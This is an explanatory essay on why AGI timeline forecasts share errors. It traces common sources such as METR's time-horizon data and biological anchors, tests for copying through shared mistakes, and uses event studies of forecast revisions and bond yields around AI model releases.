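Even without searching, a model may have learned human mistakes from its training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the average errors of models and the Metaculus crowd in five subjects, such as health and geopolitics. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.05 to 0.99, because there are only five subjects. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but the change could have been due to chance.

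The same study also tested whether the models influenced the crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because the crowd's later forecasts and the models' answers were both closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only 0.2 points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used the crowd's first forecast after 1 February 2023, so it is weak evidence about forecasters who have since had years to get used to much better systems.

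*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence about people who use AI assistants. In its experiment, 991 people forecast six questions with one of three assistants. Two assistants used an advanced model and offered forecasts, though the researchers told one of them to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. The third used a weaker model and gave no forecasts. People with either advanced assistant were 24–28% more accurate than those with the weaker one. The researchers had expected the assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and so worsen the group's pooled forecast, but the data didn't consistently show this. Six questions are too few to rule out such an effect, and one question with extreme answers strongly affected the results.

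AI advice could help each forecaster but make their average less accurate. Suppose ten people and an AI system each have errors about AGI's date with a standard deviation of 8 years, and each person moves their date halfway to the system's.

| Errors before consulting the AI | One person's error, before and after (years) | Error of the average, before and after (years) | Correlation between people afterwards |
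|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8.0 → 5.7 | 2.5 → 4.2 | 0.50 |
| People correlated at 0.6, AI independent of them | 8.0 → 5.7 | 6.4 → 5.1 | 0.80 |
| People and AI all correlated at 0.6 | 8.0 → 7.2 | 6.4 → 6.7 | 0.88 |

Each person's forecast improves in every row, but the average improves only in the middle row, where the people already share a large error that the AI system doesn't. If AI systems have learned the same mistakes about AGI that people make, the bottom row, where the average gets slightly worse, is more realistic. Using different AI products would help only to the extent that their errors differ, so a survey of which tools forecasters used would need to record the underlying model as well as the brand.

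## What does tracing cited sources show?

Two forecasters can rely on the same evidence without citing the same source. One might cite a chart from METR, and the other a forecasting model fitted to that chart. A source graph can reveal the connection by tracing both forecasts back to the same measurements. An analyst can draw one for AGI forecasts before any questions have resolved, but it mainly shows overlap in information.

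### How to build a source graph

An analyst starts with whatever reasons forecasters have written down. Modelling groups publish long explanations, and LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words per answer in the panel's first three surveys. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, each team wrote a joint summary of its members' arguments.

The analyst lists the data, models and people each text mentions, and notes whether the forecaster accepts or rejects each one. Rose Hadshar, who studied the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to the Metaculus crowd. But the team also wrote that its members probably thought Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it is for AI to generalise. Counting every mention as support would overstate Metaculus's influence on that team.

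The analyst then traces each item back to where its errors first arose. A LEAP expert's remark about "the METR results" leads to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and from there to a set of tasks and the time people need for them. News stories and blog posts about those measurements have the same origin, so the analyst merges them into one point on the graph. An organisation's name is a poor guide to which items to merge, because METR has also studied how much AI speeds up programmers and has investigated Anthropic, and those projects have their own data.

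Citation links need dates because two groups can influence each other. The AI Futures Model used METR's measurements, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher later published a simplified version of that model. Someone who cites both models is therefore relying mainly on one source.

Finally, each link needs a weight, which is the fraction of a change in the source that would pass through to the forecast. If the date implied by METR's data moved two years later, and a forecaster would then move their own date 1.2 years later, the weight is 0.6. An analyst can find the weight in a published model by changing an input and rerunning the calculation. If the forecaster gave only a paragraph of reasons, the analyst has to judge the weight or ask the forecaster, who may not know. When one source draws on another, the weights multiply. If a forecaster gives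 a survey a weight of 0.5, and its respondents gave METR's data a weight of 0.4, the forecaster's indirect weight on METR's data is 0.2.

### From weights to a correlation

A forecaster's error is the sum of the errors in their sources, each multiplied by its weight. If the sources' errors are independent and equally variable, only the sources that two forecasters share make their errors move together. Let a and b be the two forecasters' weights on one source, and let Σ mean a sum over all sources. The correlation between their errors is

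r = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

This formula has the same form as the one for a track record, with weights in place of past errors. The table applies it to two invented forecasters, A and B, whose private judgements count as separate sources.

| Source | A's weight | B's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Compute data | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
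| A's private judgement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B's private judgement | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.30. A's squared weights add up to 0.44 and B's to 0.38, so the correlation is 0.30 divided by the square root of 0.44 × 0.38, or 0.73. It is this high even though A and B have only one source in common, because METR has the largest weight in both forecasts and squaring makes large weights count for more.

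The correlation depends heavily on how reliable METR's data are compared with the other sources. When sources differ in reliability, each product and each square must be multiplied by the error variance of its source. The correlation rises to 0.92 if METR's error variance is four times that of every other source, and falls to 0.41 if it is a quarter of theirs. Nobody knows these variances for AGI, so a source graph gives only a range of correlations, even when its weights are exact.

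Missing links between sources usually make forecasters look more independent than they are. Suppose the survey's respondents had relied on METR for half of their answer. B's total weight on METR would then be 0.65, and the correlation would be 0.84. If B had cited the original AI Futures Model instead of METR, and the analyst hadn't looked up what that model used, the calculated correlation would have been zero.

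The two private judgements may also not be fully independent. If A and B belong to the same community and the errors in their private judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the overall correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.78. The effect is small here because both put little weight on private judgement. Among forecasters who work mostly by intuition, these shared errors could account for the largest part of the correlation, and tracing citations would not detect them.

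### METR's time horizons as a common source

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and many forecasters extrapolated that simple trend. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* remarked on "how much we're all focusing" on this work, which is the best available for extrapolation but is only one dataset.

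The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relies directly on METR's time horizon measurements to forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters guess what time horizon such an AI would have, then extrapolate METR's measurements to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would need. The rest of the model estimates when companies will reach that amount. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept this approach but switched to version 1.1 of METR's measurements and added newly tested models.

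Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same data more simply in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt noted that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and chose a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, after 8.6 doublings. Those doublings would take 3.2 years at the 2025 rate and 4.9 years at the historical one. If the doubling time turns out to be 40 days longer than METR's data suggest, everyone who extrapolates from those data to this milestone will predict it about 11 months too early.

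Such an error is possible because some of the measurements rest on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the most advanced models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate on 14 independent tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks also mostly involve software and are "cleaner" than real jobs, where success is harder to define and often depends on other people. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Forecasters who forget this difference will all expect AI to take over ordinary work too early.

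### The AI Futures Project changes sources

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't extrapolate time horizons. Its forecasters had been unsure what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They also disagreed with others about how sharply the trend would bend upwards.

Their preferred new method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

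Kokotajlo's estimate of the current uplift drew on three sources. The first was METR's experiment with programmers, which found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times but probably underestimated it, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The second was a survey of Anthropic staff, in which the average answer was 4 times. The third was a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research labour in general 1.7 times as productive.

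Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after an adjustment for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, who both thought the doubling time was longer. With 3.5 months, the simple calculation would give full automation of coding about six months earlier. Because of that deference, averaging Kokotajlo's date with Greenblatt's would count some of Greenblatt's judgement twice, along with the METR data that both used.

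The other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and extrapolates to the revenue the forecasters would expect once AI can automate coding. The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently". The agreement deserves some weight because the methods use different main data, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and all three use the same projections of computing power. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to set parameters before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting its parameters.

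METR was again a main source in November, but with different data. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had been gaining points on a combined benchmark score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this.

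Lifland and colleagues combined that estimate with METR's self-described guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Adding 80% of 0.9 to 1 gives about 1.7, so they assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their new dates therefore depend on Anthropic's internal data and METR's guess.

During 2026, the AI Futures Project's main sources shifted from data on METR's tasks to data from or about Anthropic. The staff surveys come from Anthropic, METR's November report concerns Anthropic, and Anthropic's sales growth informed the revenue method. A forecaster who still extrapolates time horizons therefore shares less information with the project now than METR's name on both forecasts would suggest. If one forecaster cites METR's report and another cites Anthropic's surveys, their forecasts overlap more than the citations suggest, because an unusual year at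 Anthropic would affect both.

### Biological anchors

An earlier generation of forecasts had a different common source. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra then forecast when someone could afford that much computation, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. The median date from this "biological anchors" method was 2050.

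The AI Futures Project lists Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which first gave a date of 2040, and Epoch AI's GATE, which gave 2034. Both kept the brain-based estimates of the computation AGI needs but changed the rest of the model, adding the effect of AI speeding up its own development. If the brain is a bad guide to how much computation AGI needs, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction, even though they look like separate results from three teams.

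Hadshar shows how the same assumption can enter a forecast by people who never made that assumption. The analysis ran Cotra's model with superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament about matters such as spending on computation, but kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation is needed. The table shows the probability that training such an AI would be affordable by each date. The last row gives superforecasters' direct answers to a different question, the one about Nick Bostrom.

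| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters on Bostrom affirming AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from the inputs, since the requirement is the same in both. A survey taken after the tournament suggests that the near-match between the last two rows for 2050 does not confirm the model. The median superforecaster in that survey gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, while the model with superforecasters' inputs gave about 35%. Some of the difference comes from the survey's demanding definition of transformative AI, which requires a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Even so, treating the model's output as the superforecasters' own view would be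 a mistake. On a source graph, that output links to both the superforecasters and Cotra.

Tournament teams also discussed Cotra's model in their rationales, and one team cited Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus as reasons to expect AGI sooner. The same team quoted dates from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who had combined expert surveys, an estimate from past research efforts and Cotra's biological anchors. An analyst who averaged the forecasts from Cotra, Karnofsky and the tournament would count the biological anchors at least twice, and perhaps three times.

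Dashboards that average several platforms create a simpler version of the same problem. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited one that combined Metaculus and Manifold and gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Suppose a dashboard weights two platforms equally, and a reader averages it with the Metaculus forecast. Metaculus then has a weight of 75% and Manifold 25%, though the reader may believe that three sources count equally. Even the 25% may not be independent, because one Manifold market copies a Metaculus question and its traders can see the Metaculus estimate. The graph should show a dashboard as derived from its platforms, with no data of its own.

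### What LEAP's panelists cite

LEAP has the largest published collection of reasons for AI forecasts. In its first three surveys, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words, and members of the public wrote about another million. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* summarises these rationales question by question. The summaries use words such as "many" and "a few" for how common each reason was, so an analyst would have to go back to the rationales to assign numerical weights.

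When panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, the most common reason for a high estimate was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Panelists who gave low estimates mostly didn't mention this. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The reliability of Hassabis's remark depended on one company's account of unpublished work, no matter how many experts repeated it.

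Experts also cited METR when forecasting the general pace of AI progress by 2030, but they disagreed about what its data on software tasks meant for progress more broadly. One reasoned that if the trend held, AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and considered this "moderate" progress. Another also expected AI to do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, but counted this in favour of "rapid" progress.

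METR's trend probably matters less to most LEAP panelists' AGI dates than to the modelling groups'. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028. Their median AGI dates were about two decades later, at 2050 and 2047. Much of the error in those AGI dates must therefore come from what panelists expect to happen between the two milestones. Because the same people answered both questions, an analyst with the individual answers could test this directly by checking whether those who expected the eight-hour milestone sooner also expected AGI sooner.

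### Do citations show what moved a forecast?

People sometimes cite evidence for a view they had already formed. One way to check for this is to see how much a forecast changes when the forecaster switches sources. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project went from anchoring its model to time horizons to giving most weight to coding uplift, and its dates became only slightly earlier. The two kinds of data may imply the same date, or the forecasters' expectations may have guided their choice of parameters both times. Either way, a source graph would show a large change in the evidence behind the forecast and a lower correlation with other forecasters who use METR's time horizons. If expectations guided the parameters, the actual correlation would have fallen by less than the graph suggests.

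Forecasters can also adjust a model's result for reasons that have no source. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model but gave some weight to his intuition that the milestone was less than five years away. Both adjustments are reasonable, and an analyst who ignored them and attributed the two forecasts entirely to METR, because the model used METR's data, would overestimate how closely they were linked to other forecasts based on the same data.

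Other influential sources never appear in a rationale. LEAP gives its panelists background information with each question, and they have little reason to cite something everyone has seen. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours AI would assist, it showed them a starting figure of 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Seeing 2% could have lowered every panelist's forecast. A source graph therefore needs a link from the survey's background material to everyone who answered.

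Private conversations and confidential data are harder to include in the graph. Greenblatt's estimate appears there only because Kokotajlo chose to mention it. Company employees may be unable to name the results that influenced them most. These omissions make forecasts look more independent than they are.

Forecasters can use the same dataset and still draw different conclusions from it. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both used METR's time horizons in 2025, but Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that doublings would average twice as fast as the 170-day trend before AI reached month-long tasks, and Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Greenblatt also expected a long gap, with a median of around two years, between that milestone and the full automation of research engineering. If METR's trend is misleading, both will err in the same direction, but their errors about the gap may be unrelated.

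The larger that second error is, the less the common data matter. Suppose two forecasters extrapolate METR's trend over 8.6 doublings, and the error in its doubling time has a standard deviation of 40 days. Their shared error then has a standard deviation of 0.9 years. If each also independently misjudges the later gap, with a standard deviation of 0.5 years, their total errors have a correlation of 0.78. If that standard deviation is 1.5 years, the correlation falls to 0.28, even though both forecasters would still truthfully name METR as their only dataset.

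Forecasters who revise in opposite directions after seeing the same data can still have positively correlated errors. Someone who expected an eight-hour horizon and saw a two-hour one would move their AGI date later, while someone who expected progress to stall would move theirs earlier. If METR had overstated the horizon, both dates would be earlier than they should be. The sign of a source's weight depends on how the forecast would change if the source's figure changed.

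### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

When forecasters don't name their sources, it may be possible to identify them from the forecasters' mistakes. Computer scientists face a similar problem in data integration, when they combine records from many websites. If ten sites list the same opening hours for a shop, nine may have copied the tenth. A shared unusual mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct information, because careful sites will agree on correct information without any contact.

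Suppose two sites each get 80% of entries right, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of ten wrong values. The table compares the case where the sites are independent with the case where one copies 80% of its entries from the other.

| What the two sites list | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
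| The same wrong value | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 10 that one site copied the other would raise them to 4 to 1 after one shared mistake. About 20 shared correct entries would have the same effect. Researchers use similar reasoning when they compare language models only on questions that both models got wrong.

Nobody can yet say which AGI dates are mistaken, but forecasters' explanations contain facts that an analyst can check. One LEAP panelist, forecasting the use of AI companions, wrote that about a quarter of American adults go to therapy. According to a note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, this may refer to a survey in which about 23% had received counselling, prescription medication for their mental health, or both. If a second panelist cited the figure and also left out the medication, the two probably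 read the same inaccurate summary. Two correct descriptions would be weaker evidence of a shared summary, because the panelists could easily have found the survey separately.

Some mistakes are so tempting that people make them independently. If everyone who gets an entry wrong chooses the same wrong value, a shared mistake is only about four times as likely with copying as without it, compared with 40 times in the table. Two forecasters using the same outdated figure is weak evidence of contact between them if that figure appears first in a web search, though it shows that their information overlaps. A shared mistake also isn't enough to tell who copied whom, or whether both took it from someone else. Publication dates can rule out some of these possibilities.

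Matching numbers can also be a coincidence. Greenblatt's private estimate in the August update was 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues derived the same figure from METR's report in November. Greenblatt was estimating AI's effect on the productivity of research labour, while Lifland and colleagues were estimating its effect on the overall pace of progress. Their figure follows from METR's numbers by simple arithmetic, so the match is no evidence that anyone copied Greenblatt.

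## What do simultaneous updates after model releases show?

The timing of forecasters' revisions gives some evidence of what influenced them, even when they never cite a source. If many of them move their AGI dates earlier in the weeks after a company releases a new model, they have probably reacted to some of the same news. Economists study such reactions with event studies, which compare what happens around a set of known dates with what happens at other times. An event study of AGI forecasts can detect new evidence that forecasters share, but it cannot easily distinguish reactions to the model from reactions to other forecasters.

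### How an event study works

The analyst lists the events before looking at any forecasts, so the forecasts can't influence the list. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how US government bonds responded to AI news. Its list of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI gave 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

The analyst then chooses a window around each date. A short window misses people who react slowly, and a long one includes unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi used 15 and 30 trading days (about three and six weeks) on either side. The window has to open before the release because some people see models early. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

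A forecaster's revision is the change in their date from the start of the window to the end, and both dates must be the same kind of figure. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared its old most likely year, 2027, with later figures based on medians. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so the comparison exaggerated how far the forecast had moved.

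Finally, the analyst measures how closely two people's revisions match around releases, and repeats the calculation for quiet periods. Suppose one forecaster revises by −6, −3, +2 and −5 months around four releases, and another by −4, −1, +3 and −6. Multiplying each pair and averaging the products gives 15.75. Suppose also that in four quiet periods the first revises by +1, −2, 0 and +1 months, and the second by −1, −1, +2 and +1. The average product is then only 0.5, so most of their co-movement happens around releases.

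Quiet periods are now hard to find because 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025 and many of the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi handled the overlap by assuming that the effects of nearby releases add together and estimating them jointly. To check whether their results could be due to chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. An analyst with daily AGI forecasts could do the same.

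### Three reasons for moving together

A revision has three parts:

revision = response to the common shock + response to other forecasters + private news

Only the total is visible. The table shows two invented explanations for the same pair of forecasters' updates, with variances in squared months. In the first, both forecasters respond to a release and ignore each other. In the second, they learn nothing from the release, but each moves their forecast half a month for every month the other moves.

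| | Both respond to the release | They respond to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the release | 4 | 0 |
| Response to a one-month move by the other | 0 | 0.5 months |
| Variance of each person's private news | 1 | 2.25 |
| Variance of each person's revision | 5 | 5 |
| Covariance of the two revisions | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation of the two revisions | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The right-hand column comes from solving two equations. If a and b are the two people's private news, the first person's revision is a plus half the second person's revision, and the second's is b plus half the first's. The first revision is then (a + 0.5b)/0.75, which has a variance of 5. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same variances and correlation.

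When two forecasters update together after a model release, they may both have studied the release, or they may have followed each other. The economist Charles Manski named the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem in 1993, comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which causes the movement. If both forecasters studied the release, they share evidence but have each judged it separately. If they followed each other, averaging their forecasts counts some of each person's private judgement twice.

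An analyst could use quiet periods to estimate how much forecasters influence each other, since any correlation without common news must come from people responding to each other. Subtracting this estimate from the co-movement around releases would remove all of that influence only if it were equally strong at all times. It is probably strongest just after a release, so some of it would remain in the estimated effect of the release. In a comment that Alexander quotes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Kokotajlo says that "splashy events" lead people to revisit their timelines and discuss them more with each other.

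The order in which forecasters update is more informative. The first person to publish a new date after a release can't be copying other people's published reactions. If one forecaster's revisions regularly follow another's by a week or two, and the reverse never happens, the later one may be deferring to the earlier one. But a forecaster who was just slower to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence would produce the same pattern.

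Differences in access can help show whether forecasters are responding to a new model or to each other. Suppose someone testing an unreleased model publishes an earlier AGI date than they had before. Anyone without access who changes their forecast that week is responding to the tester rather than to the model. Confidentiality agreements often prevent testers from saying anything, so clear examples may be rare.

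Some forecasters also publish revisions that no public event prompted. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project announced that its median for full automation of coding had moved roughly three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of new evidence about AI. If other forecasters' dates also moved later in the following weeks, and no disappointing release explained the change, the announcement would be the most likely cause.

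### What revisions leave out

Forecast revisions can reveal only evidence that arrives during the period being studied. Two people who learned the same mistaken rule about AI progress ten years ago may never revise it, in which case their revisions won't reveal the shared mistake. People who expected a release also won't change their forecasts when it happens. Kokotajlo said he updated less than others on the events of spring 2022 because he already had short timelines.

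Any one revision usually reflects a small part of a forecaster's total evidence. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of a revision equals the average reduction in error variance from the new evidence. If someone's error about the date of AGI has a standard deviation of 8 years, and a release typically moves their date by six months, the release removes about 0.4% of the variance (0.5²/8²). Even perfectly correlated revisions would be little evidence of whether forecasters share the remaining 99.6%.

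### The Metaculus shift of 2022–23

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after GPT-4 came out, recorded a median of January 2026 for "weakly general" AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. Over the same period, the median for "general" AI fell from mid-2057 to October 2031.

Most of this happened before ChatGPT. Alexander dates the sharp fall in the "weakly general" forecast to around April 2022, when Google published its PaLM language model. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single system that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on the forecast. An analyst who chose events by their fame would have missed the largest shift.

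Metaculus users gave different reasons for the update after PaLM's release. One wrote that PaLM showed Google could now turn money into better AI without further breakthroughs in theory. Another said it confirmed a known trend, which was predictable but still removed some uncertainty. A third, ranked among the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the crowd had been badly out of line with the field beforehand. If the third user was right, much of the movement was a late response to older evidence, and the release mainly determined its timing.

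By Alexander's account, users had earlier taken about 20 years off their forecast after GPT-3, then added about 15 back for no clear reason. An analyst should therefore check whether a revision lasts before treating it as a response to real information. The 2023 forecast of January 2026 also proved too early, as the question was still open in October 2026, which shows that a crowd can move together in the right direction and still go too far.

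A crowd's median can move even when nobody revises their forecast. Between early 2020 and The Decoder's article, the number of people forecasting "weakly general" AI grew from about 20 to 747. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than the original group, the median would have fallen as they joined. Measuring how much of the shift came from people changing their minds would require tracking individual forecasts over time.

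Other forecasts also moved earlier between 2020 and 2022. Ajeya Cotra's median went from about 2050 to 2040, and the median in surveys of AI researchers went from the 2060s to the 2050s. Cotra gave four reasons for her change, and Alexander judges that only about one and a half of them amounted to GPT models being more impressive than expected. The rest were a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI and corrections to her forecasting model, such as to the price of computing power. Attributing Cotra's whole ten-year shift to a common shock would therefore greatly overstate the shock's effect.

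### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past forecasts and the reasons they remember for changing them. The table combines some of these forecasts with forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and later updates from the AI Futures Project and from Lifland and colleagues.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
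| December 2024 | Lifland | AGI, median | 2035 → 2032 | Early results from a new timelines model, high scores on an AI research test |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI, median | 2027 → 2028 | An argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI, median | 2031 → 2033 | Corrections to the model, evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% → 15% | No very large jump in capabilities in 2025, including from GPT-5 |
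| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI, median | 2028 → end of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt the day before |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding, median | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | New METR data, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of coding, median | Early 2032 → mid-2030 | New METR data |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 → likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

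In the winter of 2024–25, Lifland moved his date earlier and Kokotajlo moved his later, narrowing the gap between them from eight years to four. The two forecasters were probably relying more on the same evidence than before. Lifland was responding to early versions of a timelines model, and Kokotajlo to an argument that became one version of that model. An event study would count their opposite revisions as a sign of independence, so an analyst should check whether forecasts converge as well as whether they move in the same direction.

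The forecast changes of August 2025 are a small example of the reflection problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Greenblatt responded by halving the probability of very short timelines. Kokotajlo then reported a later date, recommended Greenblatt's analysis and agreed with its direction. Kokotajlo could have been responding to GPT-5, to Greenblatt or to both. Kokotajlo's previous dated figure is from April, so some of the change may have happened before GPT-5 came out.

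Early in 2026 the direction reversed. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their forecasts for full automation of coding by about a year and a half. Some of this shift came from new METR measurements that both had seen. Both cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. Both also responded to other forecasters, giving a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that automated research would come soon.

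Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports an update in the same direction, from expecting AI progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be noticeably faster.

Forecasters sometimes revise their dates without any news. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's update, one forecaster placed their date for a superhuman coder closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, they wrote that they were close to Lifland, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a revision like this happens to fall near a model release, an analyst could mistake it for a reaction to the release.

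The revisions of November 2026 were larger. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. On 19 November, nine days after the project announced its new dates, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel might have responded to METR, the AI Futures Project or something else, and the date of a news story doesn't show when the group changed its forecast.

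Such claims need a baseline, as the Metaculus crowd's forecasts show. The median on Barnett's "general" AI question moved about seven months earlier between late October and early December, a period that included METR's report. But it had already been moving at about the same pace since June, by five or six months per calendar month. These three readings therefore show no clear extra response to the report, although a daily series might.

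### Bond yields and AGI forecasts

Bond investors are a useful comparison because they are unlikely to copy forecasters on Metaculus. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell around AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. Yields tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which suggests that some information got out early.

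They then sorted the releases by whether the median AGI date on Barnett's Metaculus question moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. Yields on ten-year inflation-protected bonds also tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. Results this strong across the bonds studied would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for the number of bonds tested.

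With windows of 30 trading days, the same correlation was only 0.22, and none of the bonds showed a significant correlation. Longer windows contain more unrelated news, which may have hidden the relationship. Or the shorter window may have suited these 30 releases by chance.

Other news can affect both investors and forecasters even in short windows. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields still fell around the 17 releases when they left out any one date, and that long-term yields still fell when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and news sentiment. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that investors and forecasters reacted to some of the same AI news in short windows.

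It is less clear what investors concluded about AI. Yields fell, although economic theory suggests that expecting either rapid growth or human extinction should raise long-term interest rates, because people would have less reason to save. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), also found a fall around 17 releases, and suggest that investors expect AI-driven growth to make government debt safer. Their study covers the same bond market and probably many of the same releases, so it isn't independent confirmation. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell when companies kept a model's weights private but rose when they published them. Until economists agree on the explanation, nobody can convert a change in yields into a change in when investors expect AGI.

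Even on Metaculus, the same release can appear to bring AGI closer on one question and push it back on another. The crowd's probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that pushed the AGI date later, and by 1.3 points around the other 17. That probability had been above 95% since autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so nearly all of the difference comes from early releases. Still, two forecasters who answered different questions could appear to disagree about a release even when they had drawn the same conclusion from it.

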